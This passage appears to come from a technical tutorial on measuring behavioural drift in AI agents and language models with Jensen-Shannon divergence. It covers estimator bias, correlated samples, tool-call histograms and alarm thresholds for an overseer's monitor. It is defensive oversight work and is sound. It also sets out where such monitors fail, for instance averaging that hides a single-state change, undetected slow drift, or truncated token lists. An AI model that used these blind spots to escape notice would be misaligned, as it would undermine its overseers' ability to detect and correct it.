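Pooled action frequencies depend on which states the agent visits as well as on its policy. Suppose an agent always goes left in state 1 and right in state 2. In the reference window it spends half its time in each state, so its frequencies of left and right are (0.5, 0.5). In the current window it spends 80% of its time in state 1, so they are (0.8, 0.2). The two distributions have entropies of 1 and 0.722 bits, which average 0.861, and their mixture, (0.65, 0.35), has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The JSD is therefore 0.934 − 0.861 = 0.073 bits, although the policy hasn't changed.

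In *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) used pooled actions to measure how far a robot's behaviour departs from a human expert's. Their robots learn household tasks by imitating demonstrations, and small errors can build up over a long task, a problem they call drift. They compared a policy that draws on its whole memory at every step with one that uses only the few most relevant entries, starting both from the same initial conditions as the expert. Because the actions are continuous, they divided each action dimension into fixed bins, built a joint histogram over all dimensions, and computed the JSD between the robot's histogram and the expert's.

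The policy with selective memory had a JSD of 0.06 and an average success rate of 31% in simulation, over 50 attempts per task. The policy with full memory had a JSD of 0.07 and a success rate of 22%. Shah and colleagues call the lower JSD direct evidence that selective memory reduces drift, but this seems too strong for a difference of 0.01. They don't give error bars, the number of bins or the logarithm base, and they report a single pair of values although their method yields one score per task.

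Even when the robot and the expert start in identical conditions, they can end up in different states later. A robot that drops a packet and picks it up again makes extra reaching movements, even if each is the right response to its situation. A robot could also do the right things in the wrong order and still get a perfect score. Shah and colleagues describe JSD as a diagnostic that does not determine success, since copying the expert exactly may not be the best policy when the environment is unpredictable.

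### Actions given the state

To measure a change in the policy itself, the overseer has to compare actions in the same states. The method is to choose a fixed set S of test states, feed each one to the old and new policies, record both sets of action probabilities, compute the JSD for each state and average the results:

policy divergence = (1/|S|) Σ JSD(π_old(· | s), π_new(· | s))

A rise in the divergence means that the new policy has different action probabilities in at least some of the test states. Changes in how often the agent visits those states don't affect it. If the policy is a network that outputs its action probabilities, comparing those probabilities directly also avoids the noise from counting actions.

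A third option is to treat each state-action pair as one outcome, which requires only ordinary logs. The JSD between the pair frequencies equals the JSD between the state frequencies plus a remainder due to changes in the policy. The table applies all three methods to the agent with two states. In the last row, the agent also starts going left half the time in state 2.

| Change | Pooled actions (bits) | State-action pairs (bits) | Average over both states (bits) |
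|---|---|---|---|
| Visits shift to 80/20, same policy | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0 |
| Visits stay 50/50, policy reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits shift to 80/20, policy changes in state 2 | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.156 |

In the last row, 0.073 of the 0.180 bits comes from the visits and 0.107 from the policy. This split is useful when the overseer can't query the policy, but it requires few enough states to count. A state that the agent visits in only one window adds nothing to the policy part, because the other window has no actions from that state to compare.

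Averaging over test states can hide a serious change. If a policy reverses completely in one of 100 test states and stays the same in the rest, the average JSD is 0.01 bits, the same as if every state had a JSD of 0.01 bits. Averaging the Jensen-Shannon distance instead gives 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so it puts more weight on small, widespread changes. An overseer worried about one dangerous situation should look at the largest value for any single state as well as the average.

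In *JSON-Bag*, Nguyen, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) used the average distance to check whether pooled game logs reflect differences between policies. (Their paper describes a divergence of 1 as identical distributions, but identical distributions have a divergence of 0.) They recorded the contents of every game state as text, split the text into tokens such as "a player has 2 wood", and counted the tokens over a whole game. Five agents each played 500 games of six tabletop games against copies of themselves. One agent moved at random, one looked a single step ahead, and three used versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before choosing a move.

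Nguyen and colleagues report that the distance between two agents' average logs correlates highly with the distance between their policies in all six games. This is encouraging because logs are usually easier to get than action probabilities, but the agents they compared were playing under the same rules.

The logs also changed when the researchers kept the agent the same and varied the rules. In Dots and Boxes, a classifier that matched each game to the closest average log picked the correct rule setting out of four in 100% of test games, but the correct agent out of five in only 51%. Three of the agents are variants of one algorithm, which makes them harder to tell apart. Even so, an overseer who saw such logs shift could not assume that the agent caused the change.

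### Same agent, different situation

State-conditioned comparison also works with a fixed policy and a changed state. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) used this to study agents that act on outdated information. The agents moved around an 11 by 11 grid, saw only the part near them, and had to reach a subgoal before collecting a preferred object. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the other objects sometimes swapped places.

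Rabinowitz and colleagues computed each agent's probabilities for its five possible moves with and without the swap, then averaged the JSD between the two sets. Agents that could see two squares in each direction often changed their policy when the swap happened in view, and did not change it when the swap happened out of view. The researchers preferred JSD to KL divergence because their KL estimates varied more, especially when some outcomes had very low probability.

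They also compared where the agents went afterwards, using how often each agent would occupy each square in future, with later visits discounted. This revealed changes that comparing only the next move did not. An agent that missed a swap would carry on as before and correct its course once it discovered the change. Some agents with wider views were also slow to react to swaps they could see. One barely changed its next move when its preferred object appeared right beside it, then turned towards the object a step later. An overseer who compares only the next action could miss such delayed responses.

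### Language models as policies

A language model is also a policy in this sense. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, used this view to locate what reinforcement learning had changed in two open models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained one copy of each model on mathematics, rewarding correct final answers, and another on following instructions, rewarding responses that met every stated constraint.

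They then took responses written by the original model, gave the original model and each trained model the same text up to each point, and computed the JSD between their next-token probabilities, keeping only each model's 64 most likely tokens. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the JSD at the first token ranged from 0.134 to 0.680 nats across the four trained models (the maximum possible is 0.693). In the interior of the responses, after the 63rd token and before the last 5%, the average JSD ranged from 0.0064 to 0.0314 nats. The first-token value was 9.8 to 106.7 times the interior value.

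A single average over all positions would have hidden most of this. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a first position at 0.680 nats and 999 others at 0.0064 give an average of 0.0071, barely above the interior level. Yet the divergence at the first token reflected a real difference in how the models began their responses. Models trained on instructions had come to favour opening a mathematics response with "Answer", while models trained on mathematics preferred openings such as "To" or "Alright". The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave "Answer" an average probability of only 0.4%.

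Wei and colleagues tested the effect by forcing the instruction-trained models to start with an opening that the original model favoured. Both models then solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts. In the reverse test, forcing the original models to start with a direct answer hurt Qwen3-8B-Base but had neutral or positive effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained each configuration only once, so the results do not show how much the divergence would vary between runs.

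The low interior values need careful interpretation because the original model wrote all the shared text. A model that now starts with "Answer" will rarely reach the middle of a response that starts with "To solve", so its probabilities there are weak evidence of how it continues its own responses. Any fixed set of test states has this problem if the new policy stops visiting them. An overseer can partly fix it by also comparing the two policies on states that the new policy reaches.

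### Tool calls of language-model agents

Language-model agents often act through tools, such as functions that search the web, edit a file or run a program. An overseer can count how often the agent calls each tool in two windows and compute the JSD between them. Suppose a coding agent's calls are 50% reading files, 30% editing and 20% running tests. Later, the share for running tests falls to 10%, and the agent starts making network requests, which account for 10% of its calls. The JSD is 0.062 bits, of which the network requests contribute 0.05.

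This is a pooled action histogram, so a rise in divergence could mean only that users are setting different tasks. To test for a change in the agent, the overseer would have to give the old and new versions the same tasks and compare which tools they call at the same points. Tool names leave out what the agent does with the tool. Reading a source file and reading a password file count as the same call unless the overseer records the arguments and sorts them into categories. The histogram also ignores order, such as whether the agent runs tests before or after an edit. The overseer can capture some of this by counting pairs of calls, as with pairs of symbols.

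*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures of a multi-agent system's behaviour. For tool calls, where JSD would be an obvious fit, the index instead uses a chi-squared statistic for which tools the agents call, an edit distance for the order of the calls, and KL divergence for the parameter values. It uses JSD in only one of the 12 measures, which compares the agents' predicted accuracy with their actual accuracy.

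That measure makes up 10% of the index. The index runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect stability, and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. Even if the JSD measure fell from 1 to 0, an index that started at 0.94 would only drop to 0.84, so JSD alone could not trigger an alarm.

The index also lacks evidence from real agents. Rath simulated all 847 workflows, although the paper's limitations section refers to financial services data and 18-month observation windows as if they came from the field. The reported fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% therefore results from the simulation's assumptions. The reference period would also be a problem in practice, because it covers only the first 20 interactions. If those averaged one tool call each, a tool that the agent uses for 5% of its calls would have a 36% chance of being absent from the reference, and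 its first ordinary use afterwards would look new.

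## Estimating the divergence from samples

The worked examples used exact probabilities, but a monitor only has counts. The usual approach is to divide the counts by the window length and put the resulting frequencies into the JSD formula. This plug-in estimate is almost never zero. Suppose a sender always emits A and B with equal probability, and A makes up 53 of 100 symbols in one window and 46 of 100 in the next. The estimate is 0.0035 bits, although nothing has changed. Because the estimate can't be negative, such chance differences don't cancel out over many comparisons, and their average is called the null level.

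### Deriving the null level

Suppose that both windows contain n independent samples from the same distribution p over K symbols. Write p̂_i and q̂_i for the frequencies of symbol i in the two windows. Each has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/n, so their difference averages zero and the square of their difference averages twice that variance. For small differences, JSD in nats is about ⅛ Σ (p̂_i − q̂_i)²/p_i, which averages:

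⅛ Σ 2p_i(1 − p_i)/(n p_i) = (1/4n) Σ (1 − p_i) = (K − 1)/(4n) nats

The same approximation gives the spread of the estimate. Multiplying Σ (p̂_i − q̂_i)²/p_i by n/2 gives Pearson's statistic for comparing two samples, which approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of K − 1 squared independent standard normal variables). The estimate in nats is an eighth of the sum, so 4n times the estimate approximately follows the same distribution.

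With 32 symbols and windows of 500, the null level is 31/2000 = 0.0155 nats, or 0.022 bits. The 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution is 45.0, which corresponds to 0.032 bits. The shift of a tenth of all emissions from symbol 1 to symbol 4 had a true JSD of 0.0174 bits, which is lower than the average reading an overseer with these windows would get from an unchanged agent.

The same result follows from the bias in entropy estimates. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that the plug-in entropy of N samples is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats below the true entropy, because a small sample tends to look less varied than its source. JSD is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two windows. Each window's entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n), but the mixture's is too low by only half that because it pools 2n samples. The estimated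 JSD is therefore too high by about (K − 1)/(4n), as before.

Here K is the number of symbols with positive probability, which may be smaller than the codebook. The null level can therefore change during training. If an agent with a 32-symbol codebook settles on four symbols, the null level for windows of 500 drops from 0.022 to 0.0022 bits.

For windows of different lengths n and m, the null level is (K − 1)/8 × (1/n + 1/m) nats. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives the matching chi-square formula, which is correct, although the proof discards a term of the same order as the ones it keeps. The paper describes a simulation with 10 bins and windows of 500, for which the formula gives a mean of 0.0045 nats, but it reports a mean of 0.0023 nats, which fits windows of 1,000. If the two windows start at equal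 length, lengthening only the reference window can at most halve the null level. With 32 symbols and a current window of 500, an infinitely long reference window would still leave it at 0.011 bits.

All this assumes that the overseer fixes the windows in advance. Researchers who segment DNA with JSD instead try every dividing point and keep the one with the highest divergence, which increases the values expected by chance. *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences* corrects for this search by raising the chi-square probability to a power that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, using constants fitted to simulations.

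### Why the formula fails for short windows

With 32 symbols and windows of 50, the formula gives a null level of 0.22 bits. If the symbols are equally likely, Paninski's exact expression for the average plug-in entropy gives 0.28 bits instead.

The formula fails because each symbol occurs only 1.6 times per window on average, and about a fifth of the symbols don't occur. If a symbol has frequency f in one window and is absent from the other, it adds 0.35f nats to the JSD, but the quadratic approximation, with the observed mixture in the denominator, gives only 0.25f. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021), which bounds the error of plug-in f-divergences, treats the probability of the unseen symbols separately as "missing mass".

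The formula can also give too large a value when most of the K symbols are so rare that neither window is likely to contain them. These symbols add almost nothing to the estimate, but the formula counts each one in full. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend an expected count of at least 5 for every symbol in both windows, and at least 400 samples per window. With 32 equally common symbols, the first condition requires at least 160 samples per window.

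### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction is to subtract (K − 1)/(4n). This centres the estimates on zero when the distribution has not changed, so roughly half of them become negative. Replacing the negative values with zero would bring back some of the bias. The correction does not change the spread, so with 32 symbols and windows of 500 samples, the standard deviation is still about 0.006 bits.

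If K is unknown, the overseer can correct each entropy separately. The Miller-Madow correction adds (K̂ − 1)/(2N) nats to a plug-in entropy, where K̂ is the number of different symbols in the sample. This works well when every symbol occurs many times. But with windows of 50 samples and 32 equally likely symbols, a window contains only 25 of the symbols on average, and the corrected JSD still averages 0.14 bits when the distribution has not changed. The jackknife estimates the bias by recomputing the entropy with each sample left out in turn. Paninski finds that it also fails when there are about as many symbols as samples. The bias is then large but the variance is small, so conventional error bars can be narrow and still miss the true value.

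Later estimators do better on small samples, but none works for every distribution. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (Grassberger, 2021) presents a class of estimators that are unbiased for special parameter settings, which many people had thought impossible. Paninski's analysis shows that, with a fixed number of samples, any estimator's expected value is a polynomial in the symbol probabilities. Entropy isn't a polynomial, so no single setting can be unbiased for every distribution, and the settings that remove the bias must depend on the distribution.

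Shrinkage replaces each window's frequencies with a weighted average of those frequencies and some target. If the target is the pooled frequencies of the two windows and the weight is one half, all the differences between the windows halve and the JSD falls to about a quarter of its original value. This reduces noise and real drift equally, so a fixed amount of shrinkage can make the estimated size of a change more accurate, but it doesn't make the change easier to distinguish from chance.

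Merging rare symbols reduces K. If the overseer combines the 24 rarest of 32 symbols into one category, nine outcomes remain, and the null level for windows of 500 drops from 0.022 to 0.006 bits. However, the divergence no longer reflects changes among the merged symbols. Karasan and Hekimoğlu suggest merging adjacent bins, but symbols with adjacent codebook indices may have nothing in common, so it makes more sense to merge symbols whose codebook vectors are close together.

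Longer windows reduce both the null level and the spread in proportion to 1/n. With 32 symbols, reducing the null level to a tenth of 0.0174 bits would take about 6,400 samples per window. But longer windows also delay detection and average together different stages of a changing policy.

Longer windows reduce the bias less when the list of symbols is open-ended. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, studied frequencies like those of words, where a few items are very common and many are rare. Larger samples keep adding new words, so K effectively grows with n. If the frequency of the r-th most common word falls as 1/r², the bias in JSD shrinks only as 1/√n, so a window four times as long halves it. They found the same slow decline with the plug-in estimate and three more sophisticated entropy estimators.

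A variant of JSD that replaces Shannon entropy with 1 − Σp_i² recovers the faster 1/n decline. It equals ¼ Σ (p_i − q_i)², so common symbols dominate it. It suits an overseer who logs open-ended strings and cares about the agent's main habits, but it would be poor at finding rare signals.

### A permuted baseline

The overseer can also estimate the null level directly from the data by pooling the samples from both windows, shuffling them, splitting them into two new windows of the original lengths and computing the JSD. Because shuffling mixes the windows, any remaining difference between them is due to chance. After perhaps a thousand shuffles, the overseer subtracts the average shuffled JSD from the original estimate. This works for windows of 50 samples, where the chi-square formula fails, and the spread of the shuffled values can be used to set an alarm threshold.

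The problem isn't unique to JSD. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) reports a similar upward bias in estimates of Wasserstein distance and uses permutation to calibrate them. It also describes a centred estimator from Papp and Sherlock, which subtracts the distance between two independent samples from the same distribution. For drift monitoring, an overseer could take two separate samples from the reference period and calculate:

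JSD(current, reference 1) − JSD(reference 2, reference 1)

If all three samples have the same length and distribution, the two terms have the same average, so their difference averages zero. This difference is noisier than one that subtracts the average of many shuffles, because its second term is a single estimate.

### What smoothing costs

Liu's 2026 preprint adds a small constant to every symbol count, a method called additive or Laplace smoothing, to avoid zero probabilities. With constant a, the smoothed frequency of a symbol that occurs c times is:

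(c + a)/(n + Ka)

KL divergence may need smoothed counts, and *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses a plug-in estimator modified in this way. JSD doesn't need smoothing, because it stays finite when a symbol is absent from one window, and a symbol absent from both contributes nothing.

Smoothing adds a constant a to each of the K counts in a window of n symbols. This shrinks the estimate towards the uniform distribution, which gets a weight of Ka/(n + Ka). Adding 1 to each of 32 counts in a window of 50 gives the uniform distribution 32/82, or 39%, of the weight. Suppose a symbol is absent from the reference window and occurs five times in the current one. It contributes 0.05 bits to the JSD without smoothing, but only 0.017 bits with it. Liu acknowledges that a smaller constant makes rare signals easier to detect but increases the risk of false positives.

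Smoothing can even create a divergence if the windows have different lengths. Suppose an agent emits the same symbol throughout a reference window of 5,000 samples and a current window of 50. The plug-in JSD is 0. Adding 1 to each window's 32 counts makes the symbol's frequency 99.4% in the reference window and 62.2% in the current one, which raises the JSD to 0.20 bits.

### Correlated samples

The formulas above assume independent samples, as do the approximations that Grosse and colleagues derived for the mean, variance and distribution of JSD. But successive samples from a reinforcement learning agent are usually correlated. A robot reaching for a cup at one step is probably still reaching for it at the next, so its second action adds little new information.

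The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give equally precise frequencies. Suppose that at each step an agent repeats its last symbol with probability ρ and otherwise draws a new one from p. The effective sample size is then:

n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, a window of 500 is equivalent to 167 independent samples, and with 32 symbols the null level rises from 0.022 to 0.067 bits. This is more than twice 0.032 bits, the level that independent samples would exceed only 5% of the time. Negative correlation lowers the null level. An agent that strictly alternates between A and B produces equal numbers of A and B in any window of even length, so its null level is 0.

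Some symbols persist longer than others, so no single effective sample size describes all of them exactly. Shuffling individual symbols destroys the correlation and gives a baseline that is too low, so the overseer should shuffle whole episodes or blocks much longer than the correlation lasts. Keeping only every tenth step makes the independence formula more accurate, but it throws away data without making the estimate more precise.

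Another option is to model the correlation. *Extending the Recursive Jensen-Shannon Segmentation of Biological Sequences* (2009) generalises JSD to Markov chains, where the probability of each symbol depends on the symbols before it, and compares counts of transitions. However, a chain in which each symbol depends on the previous one has 32 × 31 = 992 free probabilities instead of 31, so returning the null level to about 0.022 bits would take windows of roughly 16,000 symbols.

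### Continuous data

For continuous data, the overseer can apply the plug-in estimate to binned values. Wide bins miss small movements, but narrow ones raise the null level. In ten dimensions with ten bins each, almost every vector has a cell to itself, so the estimated JSD is close to 1 bit even if nothing has changed. Paninski proves that the plug-in estimate converges when the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of samples, but can stay biased when the two grow in proportion.

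Nearest-neighbour methods adapt to how densely the data is packed. Ré and Aguirre Varela, in *A method for continuous-range sequence analysis with Jensen-Shannon divergence*, treat the problem as one of estimating the mutual information between a discrete window label and a continuous value. One common way to do this is to draw a ball around each vector, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour from the same window, and to count the neighbours from both windows inside the ball. Call this count c. With windows of equal length, the estimate in bits is roughly:

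1 − average of log₂(c/k)

If the windows have the same distribution, about half the neighbours come from each, so c is about 2k and the estimate is near 0. If the windows don't overlap, c equals k and the estimate is 1. The full method also corrects for small counts.

Nearest-neighbour estimates depend on the scale of the data, so an activation that varies between 0 and 100 will dominate one that varies between 0 and 1. In many dimensions, the nearest and farthest vectors may also be almost equally distant. Because successive steps are correlated, the vectors nearest to a given one may be those from the steps just before and after it, in the same window. This lowers c and produces a divergence even when nothing has changed. Excluding neighbours that are close in time largely avoids this.

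A classifier works better with many dimensions. Its cross-entropy loss gives a lower bound on JSD that holds on average when the overseer measures the loss on vectors held out from training. When nothing has changed, the estimate therefore averages zero or less, so this method has no positive null level. For example, a classifier that arbitrarily outputs 40% or 60% for unchanged data gives an average estimate of −0.029 bits. With 1,000 independent test vectors, the standard error is about 0.009 bits, so a single estimate can still exceed the true JSD by chance.

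The guarantee depends on held-out data. A flexible network can memorise its training set, and the JSD estimated from its training loss would then be close to 1 bit. It is better to hold out whole episodes, because splitting the data at random by time step can put almost identical neighbouring steps on both sides. Reporting the best held-out score from twenty classifiers also biases the estimate upward, unless the overseer tests the winner on fresh data.

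### Language-model probabilities

An overseer who has two language models' full next-token probabilities after a text can compute the exact JSD between them. Often, though, only the probabilities of the most likely tokens are available.

Wei and colleagues used only each model's top 64 tokens. They gave a token zero probability under a model if it was missing from that model's list, then rescaled each list to add up to 1. They describe this as an approximation, and it can overestimate or underestimate the JSD. Suppose two models give three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.26, 0.24) and (0.5, 0.24, 0.26), and we keep only the top two from each. The true JSD is 0.0006 bits, but after truncation and rescaling it is 0.34 bits, because each model's second token now has zero probability under the other.

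Truncation can also hide a change. If the listed tokens hold 90% of the probability in one model and 60% in the other, but in the same proportions, rescaling makes the lists identical and the computed JSD is 0, although the true value is at least 0.091 bits.

With 64 tokens, the error is usually much smaller than in the three-token example, because the last tokens on the list tend to have very low probabilities. But the lists can differ a lot. For the copy of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on mathematics, Wei and colleagues found that the lists shared an average of only 43 tokens at the tenth of positions in AIME responses with the highest JSD. Large values, such as 0.680 nats at the first token, are unlikely to come mainly from truncation unless the lists leave out a lot of probability. Truncation is a more serious concern at typical positions, where the median JSD was below 0.0004 nats in every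 setting they tabulated.

A safer method is to choose one list of tokens, get their probabilities from both models, and put everything else into a single "other" category. Since merging outcomes can't increase JSD, the result is a lower bound on the JSD between the full distributions.

Sometimes the overseer has only the probabilities of tokens that a model actually produced. *DyJR* (2026) uses such data in a training method that discourages a language model from abandoning its recent successful responses. Let u be the probability of a sampled token under the current model, P, divided by its probability under the earlier model, Q. For each token, the method computes:

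f(u) = u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2)

The average of f(u) is exactly twice the JSD in nats when the tokens are sampled from Q. *DyJR* doesn't quite meet this condition, since it keeps only successful responses and takes the earlier probabilities from several past versions of the model. The paper therefore calls its measure a surrogate for JSD. The surrogate may be good enough for training, but a monitor that filtered its samples this way could report the filter's effect as drift.

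Even with correct sampling, individual terms in the estimate can exceed JSD's upper limit. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 under Q and 0.1 under P. It should contribute 0.032 nats to the JSD, but in 200 samples from Q it is absent 82% of the time and contributes nothing. If it occurs once, it contributes 0.16 nats, five times too much. Sampling from both models avoids such large errors from single tokens. The estimate then averages log₂(P/M) over the tokens from P and log₂(Q/M) over those from Q, where M is the equal mixture of P and Q, and no single term can exceed 1 bit.

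The table gives a rough guide to choosing an estimator. The limits on dimensions and sample sizes are rules of thumb.

| Data | Samples per window | Estimator | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols from a short list, independent | At least 400, with 5 or more expected per symbol | Plug-in, minus (K − 1)/(4n) | Chance variation around zero |
| Symbols from a short list, independent | Fewer | Plug-in with rare symbols merged, minus a permuted baseline | Misses changes among merged symbols |
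| Symbols from a short list, correlated | Many episodes or long blocks | Plug-in, minus a baseline from shuffled episodes or blocks | Few independent episodes |
| Open-ended strings | Any | Plug-in on a fixed set of categories, minus a permuted baseline | Depends on the categories |
| Continuous, one or two dimensions | Hundreds or more | Histogram with fixed bins, minus a permuted baseline | Misses movement within bins |
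| Continuous, up to about ten dimensions | Hundreds or more | Nearest neighbours, excluding those close in time | Sensitive to scaling |
| Continuous, many dimensions | Thousands | Classifier tested on held-out episodes | May miss a real change |
| Language model, all token probabilities | No sampling at a given position | Exact JSD | Depends on the chosen texts |
| Language model, listed tokens only | No sampling at a given position | JSD on a shared list plus "other" | Misses changes among unlisted tokens |
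| Language model, sampled tokens only | Thousands | Average over samples from both models | Misses rare tokens |

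## Setting an alarm threshold

The simplest alarm rule is a fixed cutoff, such as 0.1 bits, but how often an unchanged agent exceeds it depends on the number of symbols K, the window length n and the correlation between successive samples. The table gives approximate false alarm rates for equally common symbols. Most of them follow from the chi-square rule for the plug-in estimate. In the correlated rows, the agent repeats its last symbol with probability 0.5 and otherwise draws a new one.

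| Symbols | Samples per window | Successive samples | Unchanged agent exceeds 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | Independent | 0.3% of the time |
| 4 | 50 | Correlated | 20% |
| 4 | 200 | Independent | Almost never |
| 32 | 50 | Independent | Almost always |
| 32 | 200 | Independent | Under 1% |
| 32 | 200 | Correlated | Over 95% |

The same cutoff of 0.1 also misses real changes. Moving a tenth of all emissions from symbol 1 to symbol 4 gives a JSD of 0.0174 bits, which stays below the cutoff however much data the overseer collects.

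Hinder and colleagues treat normalisation as a separate stage of drift detection. The detector first computes a dissimilarity, such as JSD, and then converts it to a scale on which a given value always means the same thing. A common choice is the p-value, the probability of a dissimilarity at least this high if nothing has changed.

### Testing one pair of windows

If samples are independent and every symbol is common, the overseer can test for drift by multiplying the plug-in estimate in nats by 4n and comparing the result with the chi-square cutoff. For four symbols, the cutoff is 7.8 for a 5% false alarm rate and 11.3 for 1%.

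Suppose two windows of 200 have observed frequencies (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The statistic is 800 × 0.0121, or about 9.7, so the alarm sounds at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. With windows of 100, the same frequencies give about 4.8, and the alarm does not sound at either level.

Because samples vary around the true probabilities, the 5% test doesn't always detect a change. If the true probabilities change in this way, it raises an alarm about 75% of the time with windows of 200 and about 42% of the time with windows of 100. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. Every test has this limitation, because for any window size, some changes are too small to detect reliably.

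For short windows, the shuffling used for the permuted baseline also gives a significance test. The overseer shuffles and splits the pooled samples 999 times and counts the shuffled JSDs that are at least as large as the original. Adding 1 to this count and dividing by 1,000 gives the p-value, and the alarm sounds if it is 0.05 or less.

Neither test is reliable when the data are correlated. With four symbols and an agent that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.5, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 46% of the time.

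A block bootstrap keeps most of the correlation by resampling stretches of the log instead of single samples:

1. Take a log from a period in which the agent was not changing.
2. Cut it into blocks much longer than the correlation lasts. Whole episodes are a natural choice.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they fill a window of n samples. Fill a second window in the same way.
4. Compute the JSD between the two windows.
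5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times and use the 95th percentile as the threshold.

This works on correlated data if there are enough blocks. A permutation test that shuffles whole episodes also works if there are enough episodes. With three equally long episodes per window, there are 20 ways to split the six episodes between the two windows. Swapping the windows leaves the JSD unchanged, so it can take at most 10 different values. The smallest possible p-value is then 10%, so a test at the 5% level could never raise an alarm.

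### Fixed and moving references

These tests all compare the current window with a reference, and the choice of reference determines how well they catch slow drift. Suppose one symbol's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in 40 equal steps, one per window, while the others shrink in proportion. The divergence between neighbouring windows is about 0.0001 bits, but the divergence between the first and last is about 0.147 bits.

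With windows of 500 and two outcomes (this symbol or any other), the 5% cutoff is 0.0028 bits. A monitor that compares each window with the previous one will almost never detect the drift's small individual steps. If the reference stays fixed at the first window, the steps add up and the true JSD passes the cutoff by the fifth step. A compromise is to compare each window with the one ten steps earlier, which gives a JSD of at least 0.007 bits throughout the drift.

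But a fixed reference also flags ordinary learning. An agent that gets better at its task moves away from its early behaviour and usually doesn't come back, so the alarm stays on. A fixed reference may also hide a later fault, because once the agent is far from the reference, another change can leave the JSD level or even lower it. The overseer can reset the reference after investigating and accepting a change, but the monitor is then only as good as those investigations. It's sensible to run two monitors, one with a recent reference to catch sudden changes and one with an older reference to catch slow drift.

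Neither can detect a cycle that repeats in full within every window. For such cases, *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) proposes keeping a single window, recording each sample's arrival time and testing whether samples and arrival times are independent.

For symbols, the overseer can do this by dividing the record into T time slots and estimating the mutual information between the symbol and its slot. With two equal slots, this mutual information is the JSD between them. If nothing has changed and the N samples are independent, 2N times the estimate in nats roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (K − 1)(T − 1) degrees of freedom. In the 40-step example, treating each of the 41 windows as a slot gives a statistic of more than 1,400, against a 5% cutoff of 55.8. The slots must still be shorter than the period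 of any cycle the overseer wants to catch.

### False alarms over many tests

A monitor that runs for months makes many comparisons. If it applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to 100 independent pairs of windows, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is over 99%.

Overlapping windows make false alarms cluster without reducing their average number. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) ran simulations of 100 independent normal values with mean zero. After each value from the 20th on, they tested at the 5% level whether the average of all values so far differed from zero. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in about 23% of simulations, compared with 98.4% if the tests had been independent. The average number of false alarms per simulation was still 4.08, almost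 exactly 5% of 81, because each affected simulation had about 18.

If a fixed reference window is unrepresentative, the error affects every later comparison, and the alarm may sound repeatedly. A longer reference window reduces this risk.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over 100 tests, the overseer can run each test at 0.05%, which raises the cutoff for four symbols from 7.8 to 17.7. With windows of 200, the chance of detecting the four-symbol change in any one comparison then drops from about 75% to 20%. Stricter tests therefore reduce false alarms but increase the detection delay, which is the time from a change to the first alarm after it.

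For a monitor with no planned end, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is a more useful figure. A 5% test on independent windows raises a false alarm every 20 windows on average, or every 4,000 samples if each window holds 200. Ackerman and colleagues warn that one false alarm per 100 observations may look acceptable in a short experiment but be far too many in use, where something like one per 5,000 may be necessary.

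A change point model controls the rate of false alarms. After every observation, it splits the record in two at each possible point, finds the largest difference between the two parts, and compares it with a cutoff that rises over time. The cutoffs keep the probability of a false alarm the same at every step, given that none has occurred yet. At a probability of 0.0002 per step, the average run length (the mean number of observations before a false alarm) is 5,000.

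A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise a false alarm early. For example, if it has a 50% chance of a false alarm in the first window and otherwise raises its first one in window 2,000, its average run length is about 1,000 windows.

### Adding up small amounts of evidence

Separate tests throw away near misses. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead, so that a small but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. If the overseer knows the old distribution p and the new one q, each symbol x updates the total:

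S = max(0, S_previous + log₂(q(x)/p(x)))

In the four-symbol example, symbol 1 subtracts 0.415 bits from the total, symbol 4 adds 1 bit and the others add nothing. The average contribution is −0.066 bits per symbol before the change, so the total keeps falling back to zero, and +0.075 bits afterwards. A cutoff of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 symbols before a false alarm. After the change, the total takes about 13.3/0.075, or 176, symbols to reach the cutoff.

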